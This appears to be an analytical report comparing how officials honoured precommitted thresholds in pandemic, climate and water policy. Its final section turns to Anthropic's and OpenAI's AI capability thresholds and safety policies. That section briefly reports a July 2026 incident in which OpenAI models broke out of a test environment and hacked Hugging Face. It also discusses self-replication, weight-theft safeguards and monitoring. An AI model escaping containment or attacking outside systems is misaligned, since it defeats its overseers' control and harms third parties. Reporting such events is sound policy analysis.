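| Expiry | With each state's regulations, after a few weeks | June 30, 2021 |

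The federal law also lifted the brake in a district once its incidence had been below 100 for five working days in a row, as a Constitutional Court order published by Omnilex (2021) explains. Classroom teaching had a separate threshold of 165, according to a legal note from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament.

The states could have delayed the law in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents them. Some of their leaders criticised it bitterly there on April 22, but the chamber let it pass (Bundesrat's *1003. Sitzung* (2021)). It may have suited some leaders that parliament would now take the blame for closing shops. Other states had already acted on their own. Brandenburg, for example, introduced a night curfew above the threshold of 100 from April 19, five days before the federal one began (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Coronavirus* (2021)).

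In a Bundestag motion, opponents of the law argued that it stripped the states of any choice of measures, left citizens with only the Constitutional Court to appeal to, and relied on a measure, the case count, that was too weak to trigger such restrictions automatically. The case count depends partly on how many people get tested, and it can't distinguish an outbreak in a school from one in a nursing home. In November 2021 the court rejected complaints against the federal brake. LabourNet Germany (2021) reproduces the court's finding that the school closures were permissible given what was known in April.

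It is much harder to tell whether the automatic version controlled the epidemic better. National incidence peaked at about 170 within days of the law taking effect, too soon for the law to explain the turn, and fell below 100 by mid-May. Vaccination, warmer weather, greater caution and the states' own measures probably all contributed. The federal law was also stricter, and the danger was plainer by then, so more leaders might have complied even with a voluntary brake. The law clearly changed the default. In March a reluctant state leader could keep shops open by not issuing a regulation, but after April 24 shops in the state's worst-hit districts closed unless parliament changed the law.

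Parliament still allowed shops to serve customers by appointment with a negative test up to an incidence of 150, which was close to what Merkel had criticised in March. It also let the brake expire in June. When national incidence passed 400 that November, no automatic brake applied, and politicians had switched to thresholds based on hospital admissions. They had good reason to switch, because vaccination had made each case less dangerous on average. Even so, a prediction of Germany's response based on its 100-case rule would have been right for at most about ten weeks.

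Governments that agree on common AI thresholds could face the same gap between what they agree to and what their laws require. They may jointly state that restrictions "take effect" at a certain capability, but each country still has to adopt them at home, under pressure from its own companies.

### New York's 3 percent

When New York City reopened its schools in September 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced that he would close them again if the city's seven-day average rate of positive coronavirus tests reached 3 percent. Michigan Public (2020) described this as the most cautious threshold in the federal guidelines for schools.

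On November 18 the average reached 3.00 percent. De Blasio said officials had spent some time "double checking it", according to the NYC Office of the Mayor's *Transcript* (2020), and he closed the schools from the next morning. NBC News' *NYC schools to close as city reaches 3 percent test positivity threshhold* reports that the state of New York, which counted tests differently, put the city's rate at about 2.5 percent that day, so the schools would have stayed open if the mayor had used the state's figure.

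No official in these cases kept a promise more exactly than de Blasio, but he kept it for only 11 days. Parents pointed out that some neighbourhoods had positive-test rates below 2 percent and that only 0.19 percent of tests in schools had been positive (West Side Rag, 2020). Restaurants could still serve customers indoors. On November 29 de Blasio dropped the 3 percent rule and announced that elementary schools would reopen on December 7, Michigan Public reported, although the city's rate was still above 3 percent. A state rule that would close schools at 9 percent stayed in place, according to Chalkbeat's *Could NYC school buildings shutter again?* (2020).

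He may well have been right to drop it. The citywide rate was only a proxy for the risk inside schools, and by November, before the closure, the city had direct evidence that this risk was low. But raising the threshold when the rate was 2.9 percent would have looked like breaking a promise, while after the closure angry parents supported the change. Officials who have published a threshold may wait until it is crossed to make a correction they should have made earlier.

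### Bonds that paid by formula

The World Bank replaced the official's decision with fixed conditions. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when poor countries struggled to raise money quickly, it set up a fund backed partly by "pandemic bonds". Investors who bought the riskier bonds in 2017 received interest 11.1 percentage points above a standard market rate, according to Gulf Times. In return, they would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met the conditions, which covered its size, spread and growth.

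The World Bank's pandemic bonds had not paid out during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that killed more than 2,000 people. In early April 2020 they did not pay out for Covid-19 either, because reported cases in the relevant countries had not grown fast enough. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?* describes the calculation, which used December 31, 2019 as the start of the outbreak.

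On April 16, an independent firm found that the outbreak had met every condition for a payout (World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*). It had met the last of them on March 31, when the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases (Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*). By April 24, those countries had reported 35,195 cases (Artemis). On April 27, the bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each (World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020)). The countries had received all of the money by the end of September, and the bank closed the fund the following April (World Bank 2020).

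The payout was automatic once its conditions were met, but it still came nearly four months after the official start of the outbreak because of how those conditions were written. Investors didn't want to pay for a false alarm, so the conditions required a lot of proof. They also relied on reported cases, and countries with few test kits report few cases. An automatic trigger can guarantee a response to a danger only if someone is measuring that danger well.

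### Why some governments moved in February

WHO alerted every government on the same day in January 2020, so the countries that failed to act had been warned. According to the Independent Panel, they delayed because many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than a public health campaign with uncertain benefits.

A minority of countries did act early, a few of them before their first confirmed case. The Panel studied 28 countries, chosen to include the best, worst and middling death rates, and found that those that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. Choosing countries by their death rates can exaggerate such differences, but it ensures that the sample includes successful responses.

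Many of the countries that acted early were in East and South-East Asia, where SARS, another coronavirus disease, had spread in 2003. Their governments had since set up central health agencies and clear chains of command, and they adapted existing plans to the new virus. Countries that had fought Ebola also used their experience, although it is a very different disease. Officials in all these countries may have had better institutions, but they also had less to imagine, like the Princeton students who saw a card instead of having to imagine it.

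Waiting also made it harder to act later, because a government that decided in March to do what WHO's advisers had recommended in January might no longer have the means. In early February WHO warned that masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive. By March manufacturers were about 40 percent short of what the world needed, and the stockpiles that governments had built after the 2009 pandemic had run down. Countries that started tracing contacts once the virus was widespread often had to stop.

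## What did officials do when climate thresholds were crossed?

Officials usually have years to respond when a climate threshold is crossed, compared with days or weeks in a pandemic, and new measurements arrive on a known date. This should make their responses easier to forecast, but it also gives opponents of a response time to get rid of it.

Some climate thresholds have a consequence written into law. Others, such as the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, have none.

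### A levy that rose when emissions missed a target

In June 2005 the Swiss government proposed a levy of 35 francs per tonne of CO2 from heating fuels. Parliament debated it until March 2007, then agreed to start at 12 francs, with later stages that depended on whether emissions met interim targets, according to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008*. Members who opposed the levy could therefore hope that the later stages would never take effect.

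All the steps took effect. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2012) contains the conditions for those from 2014 onwards.

| From | Francs per tonne | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 | Missed interim target |
| 2010 | 36 | Missed interim target |
| 2014 | 60 | 2012 emissions above 79% of the 1990 level |
| 2016 | 84 | 2014 emissions above 78% |
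| 2018 | 96 | 2016 emissions above 73% |
| 2022 | 120 | 2020 emissions above 67% |

The levy could rise more if emissions missed their target by a wider margin. In 2016, for example, it would have risen to only 72 francs if emissions had been between 76 and 78 percent of the 1990 level.

Parliament had not required any of these later rises. Under the climate act, reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011), the government "may" raise the levy to a maximum of 120 francs after a missed target. The government made these rises mandatory in its own ordinance. It could have amended the ordinance to avoid a rise, but it let each one take effect.

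In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a wider climate law that would have raised the levy's ceiling to 210 francs. The old law, including its levy, stayed in force. A few weeks later, new figures showed that heating emissions in 2020 had been 31 percent below the 1990 level, short of the required 33 percent. Le News' *Swiss CO2 taxes to rise in 2022* (2021) reported that this shortfall would trigger the rise to 120 francs.

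The ordinance made the government's response unusually easy to predict, because anyone who could forecast emissions could look up the new rate without guessing what ministers would believe or want. But the levy has now reached its legal maximum, so the rule can no longer raise it, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics*.

### A tax that France froze

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and had raised it to €44.60 per tonne by 2018. A budget law scheduled further rises every January, up to €86.20 in 2022. The rises depended on the date and not on emissions, so France had precommitted to them without tying them to a threshold.

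Fuel prices were already climbing in 2018, and on November 17 hundreds of thousands of people in yellow vests blocked roads across France. The next day the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, said on television that the government would not change its policy. On December 4 he suspended the January rise for six months, saying that no tax was worth endangering the nation's unity, and a day later the government cancelled the rise for all of 2019. The tax stayed at €44.60 for years.

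Philippe's statement was a response forecast that held for 16 days. He may have meant it partly as a signal to the protesters, which would make it weaker evidence of what he privately expected.

The size of the increases doesn't explain why France gave way and Switzerland did not. French taxes on diesel were due to rise by about 6.5 euro cents a litre in January 2019, including a separate increase to bring the tax on diesel closer to the tax on petrol. The largest Swiss increases, of 24 francs per tonne of CO2, each added about 6 centimes to the price of a litre of heating oil, which releases about 2.65 kilograms of CO2 when burned.

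The Swiss levy had other advantages. It does not apply to petrol or diesel, so it spares people who have to drive to work. Residents and businesses get about two-thirds of the money back, and companies can avoid the levy by accepting binding emission targets, according to the International Energy Agency's *CO2 Act*. France put most of the revenue from its tax into the general budget, but returning the money might not have saved the tax. When Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people in 2019, they found that most would reject a carbon tax even if the government shared out the revenue equally, largely because they overestimated how much they would lose.

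### Water cuts on the Colorado River

Seven US states share the Colorado River with Mexico. Until 2007 the federal government had no rule for a shortage, because it had never had to declare one. After eight years of drought, the states and the government agreed on the *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (Department of the Interior, 2007), which would let water users "know when, and by how much" deliveries would fall.

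Each August, officials project how high Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, will be on January 1. Under the 2007 guidelines, a projection at or below 1,075 feet required cuts for the coming year. The table lists these cuts in acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), along with the cuts for 2027 and 2028 from the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026).

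| Projected level of Lake Mead | Arizona | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 320,000 | 13,000 | 0 |
| 1,025 to 1,050 feet | 400,000 | 17,000 | 0 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 480,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2027 and 2028, at any level | 760,000 | 50,000 | 440,000 |

California lost no water under the 2007 guidelines because its claim is older than its neighbours' claims, as the Water Education Foundation (2020) explains.

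In August 2021 officials projected a level of 1,065.85 feet for Lake Mead and declared the first shortage the same day, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation announces 2022 operating conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2021). Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, 18 percent of its share, because the states had agreed to extra cuts in a 2019 drought plan. Farmers in Pinal County bore most of the loss, according to JD Supra (2021).

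The following summer, federal officials threatened water cuts beyond those required by written rules, but did not impose them. In June 2022 the head of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, told Congress that water users had to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023. She gave the states 60 days to agree on how, and warned that the bureau could "act unilaterally to protect the system" (Los Angeles Times, *Tensions grow in Colorado River negotiations*, 2022). The deadline passed on August 15 without an agreement. The government imposed none of the threatened cuts (Trotta and Ochs, *U.S. spares Western states from Colorado River water cuts*, 2022) and set no firm new deadline (KUNC, *No firm new deadline for Colorado River basin states’ conservation plans*, 2022).

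Yet the Water Resources Research Center's *Weekly Wave* (2022) reports that on August 16 the same bureau announced a deeper shortage for 2023 under the written rules. With the same evidence about the same river, officials made the cuts for which the size and the losers had been settled years before, but held back from those they would have had to design and defend themselves. The threatened cuts were also harder to impose, because they were roughly three to six times as large as those under the written rules, which took about 0.7 million acre-feet from Arizona, Nevada and Mexico. In 2023, after a wet winter, the three downstream states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal payments.

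Officials applied the 2007 Colorado River guidelines faithfully, but the reservoirs kept falling. According to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), two decades of measures had "not been sufficiently robust" to stop the decline. By August 2026, Lake Mead was at a record low.

The seven states could not agree on a replacement for the 2007 guidelines, which expire at the end of 2026. They missed a federal deadline in November 2025 (Axios' *Arizona seeks federal action on Colorado River* (2025)), and repeated meetings between their governors and the interior secretary also failed. In August 2026 the secretary set the rules for 2027 and 2028 himself. The three downstream states will lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year, whatever the level of the lake. That is two and a half times the largest cut in the 2007 guidelines.

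If officials project that Lake Mead will fall below 1,010 feet, the new rules require the secretary only to consult the states, tribes and others about what to do. This leaves him free to choose a response that suits conditions at the time. But farmers can no longer look up what will happen to their water in a worse drought, as the 2007 guidelines were meant to let them do.

The replacement plan may not last either. Nevada sued within three days of its adoption, saying the state could eventually lose more than 70 percent of its water (Galang (2026), *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations*). The plan imposes no cuts on the four upstream states (Water Resources Research Center (2026), *Nevada Sues Over New Colorado River Plan’s ‘Devasting’ Cuts*). Arizona asked to join the case in October (Casanova (2026), *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging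 Federal Colorado River Plan*), and in early November the federal government was asking for more time to respond (Klepp (2026), *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

### Germany's duty to present a plan

Germany's 2019 climate law set a yearly emissions limit for each sector of the economy, such as transport or buildings. If a sector exceeded its limit, the law automatically required the responsible ministry to present an emergency programme within three months. The law required only a plan for bringing the sector back under its limit in later years.

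Transport missed its limit three years running. Emissions in the table are in millions of tonnes.

| Year | Limit | Actual | What the transport ministry did the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145 | 148 | Presented a weak programme |
| 2022 | 139 | 148 | Pointed to the government's general climate plans |
| 2023 | 133 | 146 | Pressed for a change in the law |

The government's expert council found the 2022 programme so inadequate that it declined to examine it in detail. The law set no penalty for an inadequate programme. The minister, Volker Wissing, had also inherited the duty from a previous government, and his party opposed a general speed limit on motorways, one of the quickest ways to cut emissions.

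Environmental groups sued, and in November 2023 the Oberverwaltungsgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, a regional administrative court, ordered the government to adopt an emergency programme that would keep transport and buildings within their limits until 2030. The government could still appeal.

By then the governing coalition had agreed to change the law. In April 2024 Wissing warned that if parliament didn't pass the change soon, he would have to propose a ban on driving at weekends. Parliament passed the change two weeks later. Ministries no longer have to answer for missing their own yearly targets. Instead, the government as a whole must act if projections show, two years in a row, that the country will exceed its total emissions budget up to 2030.

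The argument for judging emissions by their total prevailed only after the duty had become a serious problem for one minister. The argument is respectable, since a tonne of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a power station, and Germany's total emissions in 2023 were within the overall limit. But it was just as good in 2019, when parliament chose separate limits so that no ministry could leave the work to another. The new test also relies on projections, which are easier to dispute than the previous year's emissions.

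The government still faced legal constraints after the reform. In January 2026 Germany's highest administrative court dismissed the government's appeal in a separate case about the national climate programme (White & Case's *Climate litigation in German federal courts*). The court held that the national targets are binding and that environmental groups can sue to have an inadequate programme expanded (Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026)). The cabinet adopted a new programme on March 25, 2026, days before a legal deadline.

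Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Stellungnahme Klimaschutzprogramm* (2026), a submission by one of the groups that sued the government, put the expected excess emissions up to 2030 at 169 million tonnes in transport and 110 million in buildings. German courts have fairly reliably made the government write plans, but those plans don't necessarily reduce emissions. An AI law that obliges a company or ministry to "present measures" after a bad test result could likewise produce plans without reducing the danger.

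### The first year above 1.5°C

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the average for 1850 to 1900, which made it the first calendar year above 1.5°C.

One such year does not breach the Paris goal, because the goal concerns long-term warming and a natural fluctuation such as El Niño can make a single year unusually hot. The agreement does not specify how to measure long-term warming, but scientists generally use a 20-year average. Using several methods, the organisation estimated long-term warming at between 1.34 and 1.41°C in 2024.

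A long average is the better measure of the climate, but it recognises a crossing late. Suppose the world warms steadily by 0.25°C per decade. The average of the past 20 years then equals the temperature ten years ago, so when it reaches 1.5°C, the current temperature is already:

1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75°C

Scientists can shorten the delay by combining recent measurements with forecasts. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues argued in 2025 that the first single year above 1.5°C most probably falls within the 20-year period whose average will reach that level. This gave officials an early warning, but any who did not want one could still truthfully say that the world had not yet missed its goal. The Paris Agreement allowed them this freedom from the start, whereas the US Congress had to keep rewriting its budget rules to get something similar.

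The agreement did not require anyone to respond to the hot year, and it is hard to find a response. On January 20, 2025, ten days after the announcement, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the agreement, as he had promised in his campaign. The news site Carbon Brief counted only 13 of the 195 parties that met the February deadline for new national climate plans. At the UN climate conference in Brazil that November, more than 80 countries wanted an agreement on a roadmap away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not include one. The UN's environment programme calculated that warming would still reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carried out all their pledges.

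These events would probably have happened even if 2024 had been a little cooler, so they aren't evidence that governments reacted badly to the crossing. Governments seem hardly to have reacted to it. The 1.5°C goal may have done more good before the crossing. A 2018 scientific report on what the goal would require helped persuade many governments to adopt net-zero emissions targets, and expected warming has fallen by about a degree since 2015. A threshold with no consequence attached can still shape plans while people hope to stay below it, but it doesn't specify what they should do once they have crossed it.

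### When unusual heat stops seeming unusual

Slow change may also weaken the wish to respond. Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues studied this in 2019 using more than 2 billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the local average for the 1980s and measured how much people posted about the weather.

People posted more when the temperature was unusual for the season, but the effect faded in counties where temperatures had been similar in recent years. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of about two to eight years ago.

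A simple calculation shows why this matters. If people's idea of normal is centred on the temperature five years ago, and the world warms by 0.025°C a year, the current year will always seem warmer than normal by:

5 × 0.025 = 0.125°C

The part of the danger that people notice stays the same whether total warming has reached 1°C or 3°C, even though the danger keeps growing.

People's social media posts still became more negative in extreme temperatures, even in places where they had largely stopped mentioning the temperature. People may therefore suffer from a change without thinking it worth mentioning, so politicians hear less about it.

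The study is indirect evidence about officials. Twitter users are not typical citizens, let alone ministers, and posting about the weather is different from supporting a policy. Officials also get reports that compare each year with a fixed nineteenth-century baseline, so the study is better evidence about whether they will feel pressure to act than about whether they will notice that a threshold has been crossed.

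The effect could be stronger or weaker with AI. In the calculation, faster change looks more unusual, and AI models improve much faster than the climate warms. But people may get used to a new model within months. An official who compares each model with the previous one could see only modest improvements and never feel that any of them had crossed a threshold.

### Who paid and who could stop it

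| Measure | Who bore the cost | What was automatic | Who could change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss levy | Users of heating fuel, with much of the money returned | The rise | The government | Rose to its ceiling |
| Colorado River guidelines, 2007 | Mainly Arizona farmers | The cuts | The interior secretary, after consulting the states | Lasted their full term |
| German climate law | Potentially drivers | The duty to present a plan | Parliament | Duty removed after three misses |
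| French carbon tax | Drivers and people heating with fossil fuels | The rise | Parliament | Frozen within three weeks |
| 1.5°C goal | Nobody in particular | Nothing | Not applicable | No clear response |

How easily officials could repeal a measure seems to have mattered only when someone with enough influence wanted it repealed. The Swiss government could have stopped a rise by amending its own ordinance, which is simpler than passing a law, but it never did. In France, the pressure came from a protest movement that had blocked the roads. In Germany, it came from the minister who had to obey the rule, whose party's votes kept the coalition in power. Arizona's farmers had no such influence, because their state could reduce its losses only if others agreed to take more.

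The five cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, and the measures that lasted were also fairly mild. Switzerland kept missing its emissions targets while the levy rose, and Lake Mead kept falling while the cuts took effect. The levy and the cuts each had a maximum set years earlier, when the problem looked smaller. A government could carry out an AI rule just as faithfully and still do too little if the rule's strongest safeguard was designed for much weaker models.

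## Did AI companies follow their own capability thresholds?

AI companies have written the most specific if-then commitments on AI, and since 2025 their models have met several of the conditions. The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI committed to do with what they did. In the last column, "followed" means the company did what its policy required, "reinterpreted" means it acted after narrowing or redefining the requirement, and "rewritten" means it changed the commitment before the commitment applied.

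| Condition | Commitment beforehand | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a model can copy itself and survive on its own | Stronger safeguards | Required only more testing and preparation from October 2024 | Rewritten |
| Anthropic: a model may help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards against misuse and theft | Switched them on in May 2025, after narrowing the theft standard | Misuse: followed. Theft: reinterpreted |
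| Anthropic: safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause | Dropped the commitment in February 2026 | Rewritten |
| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Since February 2026, mainly disclosure and planned safeguards | Redefined the threshold in July 2026 and declared it met in November | Reinterpreted, possibly declared late |
| OpenAI: a model reaches "Critical" cyber capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Paused some work in August 2026 and released the model in September | Reinterpreted |

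### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because the company found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

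The first rewrite came in October 2024. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to replicate itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, but now made it a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer believed that this ability, at the level originally considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly moved self-replication from the categories with thresholds to a list of capabilities that need more research.

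Both companies may have been right that self-replication was a poor measure of danger. But outsiders may have been counting on it as a warning, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project were.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the model posed a low risk of significantly helping a person with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could give such help. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's researchers prioritised these classifiers largely because of the policy, and that the policy led busy teams across the company to cooperate on them. This is good evidence that a commitment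 can change what a company does.

Anthropic's record is less flattering on the other half of ASL-3, protecting the model's weights from theft. On May 14, eight days before the release, it revised the policy so that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute. Karnofsky later said that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some had thought it should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The requirement may well have been unclear from the start, but Anthropic clarified it just before it had to comply, and chose the interpretation that was easier to meet.

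### The commitment to pause

Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost, but did not expect to be able to do the same for higher levels. Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers by then. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it enough to have a similar effect.

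In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates the company's own plans, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Both conditions would be hard to establish because, as Karnofsky notes, companies know little about one another's safeguards or unreleased models.

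Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited slow government action and a "zone of ambiguity", in which its biology tests did not show whether the risk was low or high.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft. He told *TIME* that Anthropic had evidently decided to put its safety plans into "triage mode" because ways of measuring and reducing risk were falling behind what the models could do (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). He also called the change further evidence that society is not prepared for the potential catastrophic risks (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*). He therefore seems to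 be criticizing the state of the field at least as much as the company.

### Learning or giving way?

Karnofsky presents the rewrite as a lesson learned from the old policy's design flaws. He began pushing for it in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, so it was not a last-minute attempt to avoid the consequences of a test result. He found that ambitious but achievable goals, such as making the model resist misuse, motivated staff, but that the ASL-4 goals were so daunting that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope for more time. The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and let outsiders review it in some cases.

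The other reading is that Anthropic gave way to competitive pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he credited its candour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

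Each reading explains a different part of the rewrite. Anthropic seems to have learned that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. That is a good reason to change how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not to stop promising to pause once one has. Anthropic justified that change mainly by what its rivals would do. But METR had already warned in 2023, when it introduced the idea of such policies, that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it explicitly told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

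Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed that clause. He leaned against it because he expected nobody to be alarmed and other companies to conclude they could scrap a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He may be right about the reaction, but rewriting the policy early also spared Anthropic from making the declaration.

### A threshold at twice the speed

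The February policy kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026, and the threshold is now met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

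In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

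In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

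METR published a second study the same day, based on internal data and interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

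In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

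A threshold at exactly 2 is of little use when the estimates range from 1.3 to 3. If the August estimate of 1.97 was as uncertain as METR's later one, the true figure had a slightly less than 50% chance of being above 2. Anthropic could reasonably have decided either way, but it stated its conclusion more firmly in public than in its private analysis.

This is also an early test of one argument for the February rewrite. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about its models' risks once an unwelcome conclusion no longer had drastic consequences. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic did declare the threshold crossed, which it might not have done if that had meant a pause, but it first gave the public a misleadingly clear "not yet".

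The February policy requires an outside review of a report on models this capable if Anthropic redacts the report significantly. The company also plans safeguards such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. It would have to delay its models only in the two situations involving competitors. According to Karnofsky, crossing a similar threshold in the old policy would have meant a pause or slowdown. Anthropic removed that requirement less than nine months before it announced the crossing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's securities filing that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide effort.

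### OpenAI at "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could cause severe harm while still inside the company. In cybersecurity, "Critical" means roughly that a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help.

When OpenAI published this version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them. A group of senior staff advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

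On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described stricter security and monitoring, and a pause limited to activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

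On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a larger interruption. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

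The threshold probably explains the restrictions of August 7 better than it explains the two-week pause. The pause was over by August 18, so it must have started by about August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later described the pause as coming after a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

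OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

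OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework as written. The framework required it to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards but set no minimum delay, and OpenAI started listing safeguards on the day it announced the possible crossing. The company also reported "great cost and delays" from the new security measures overall, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power used for the monitored work.

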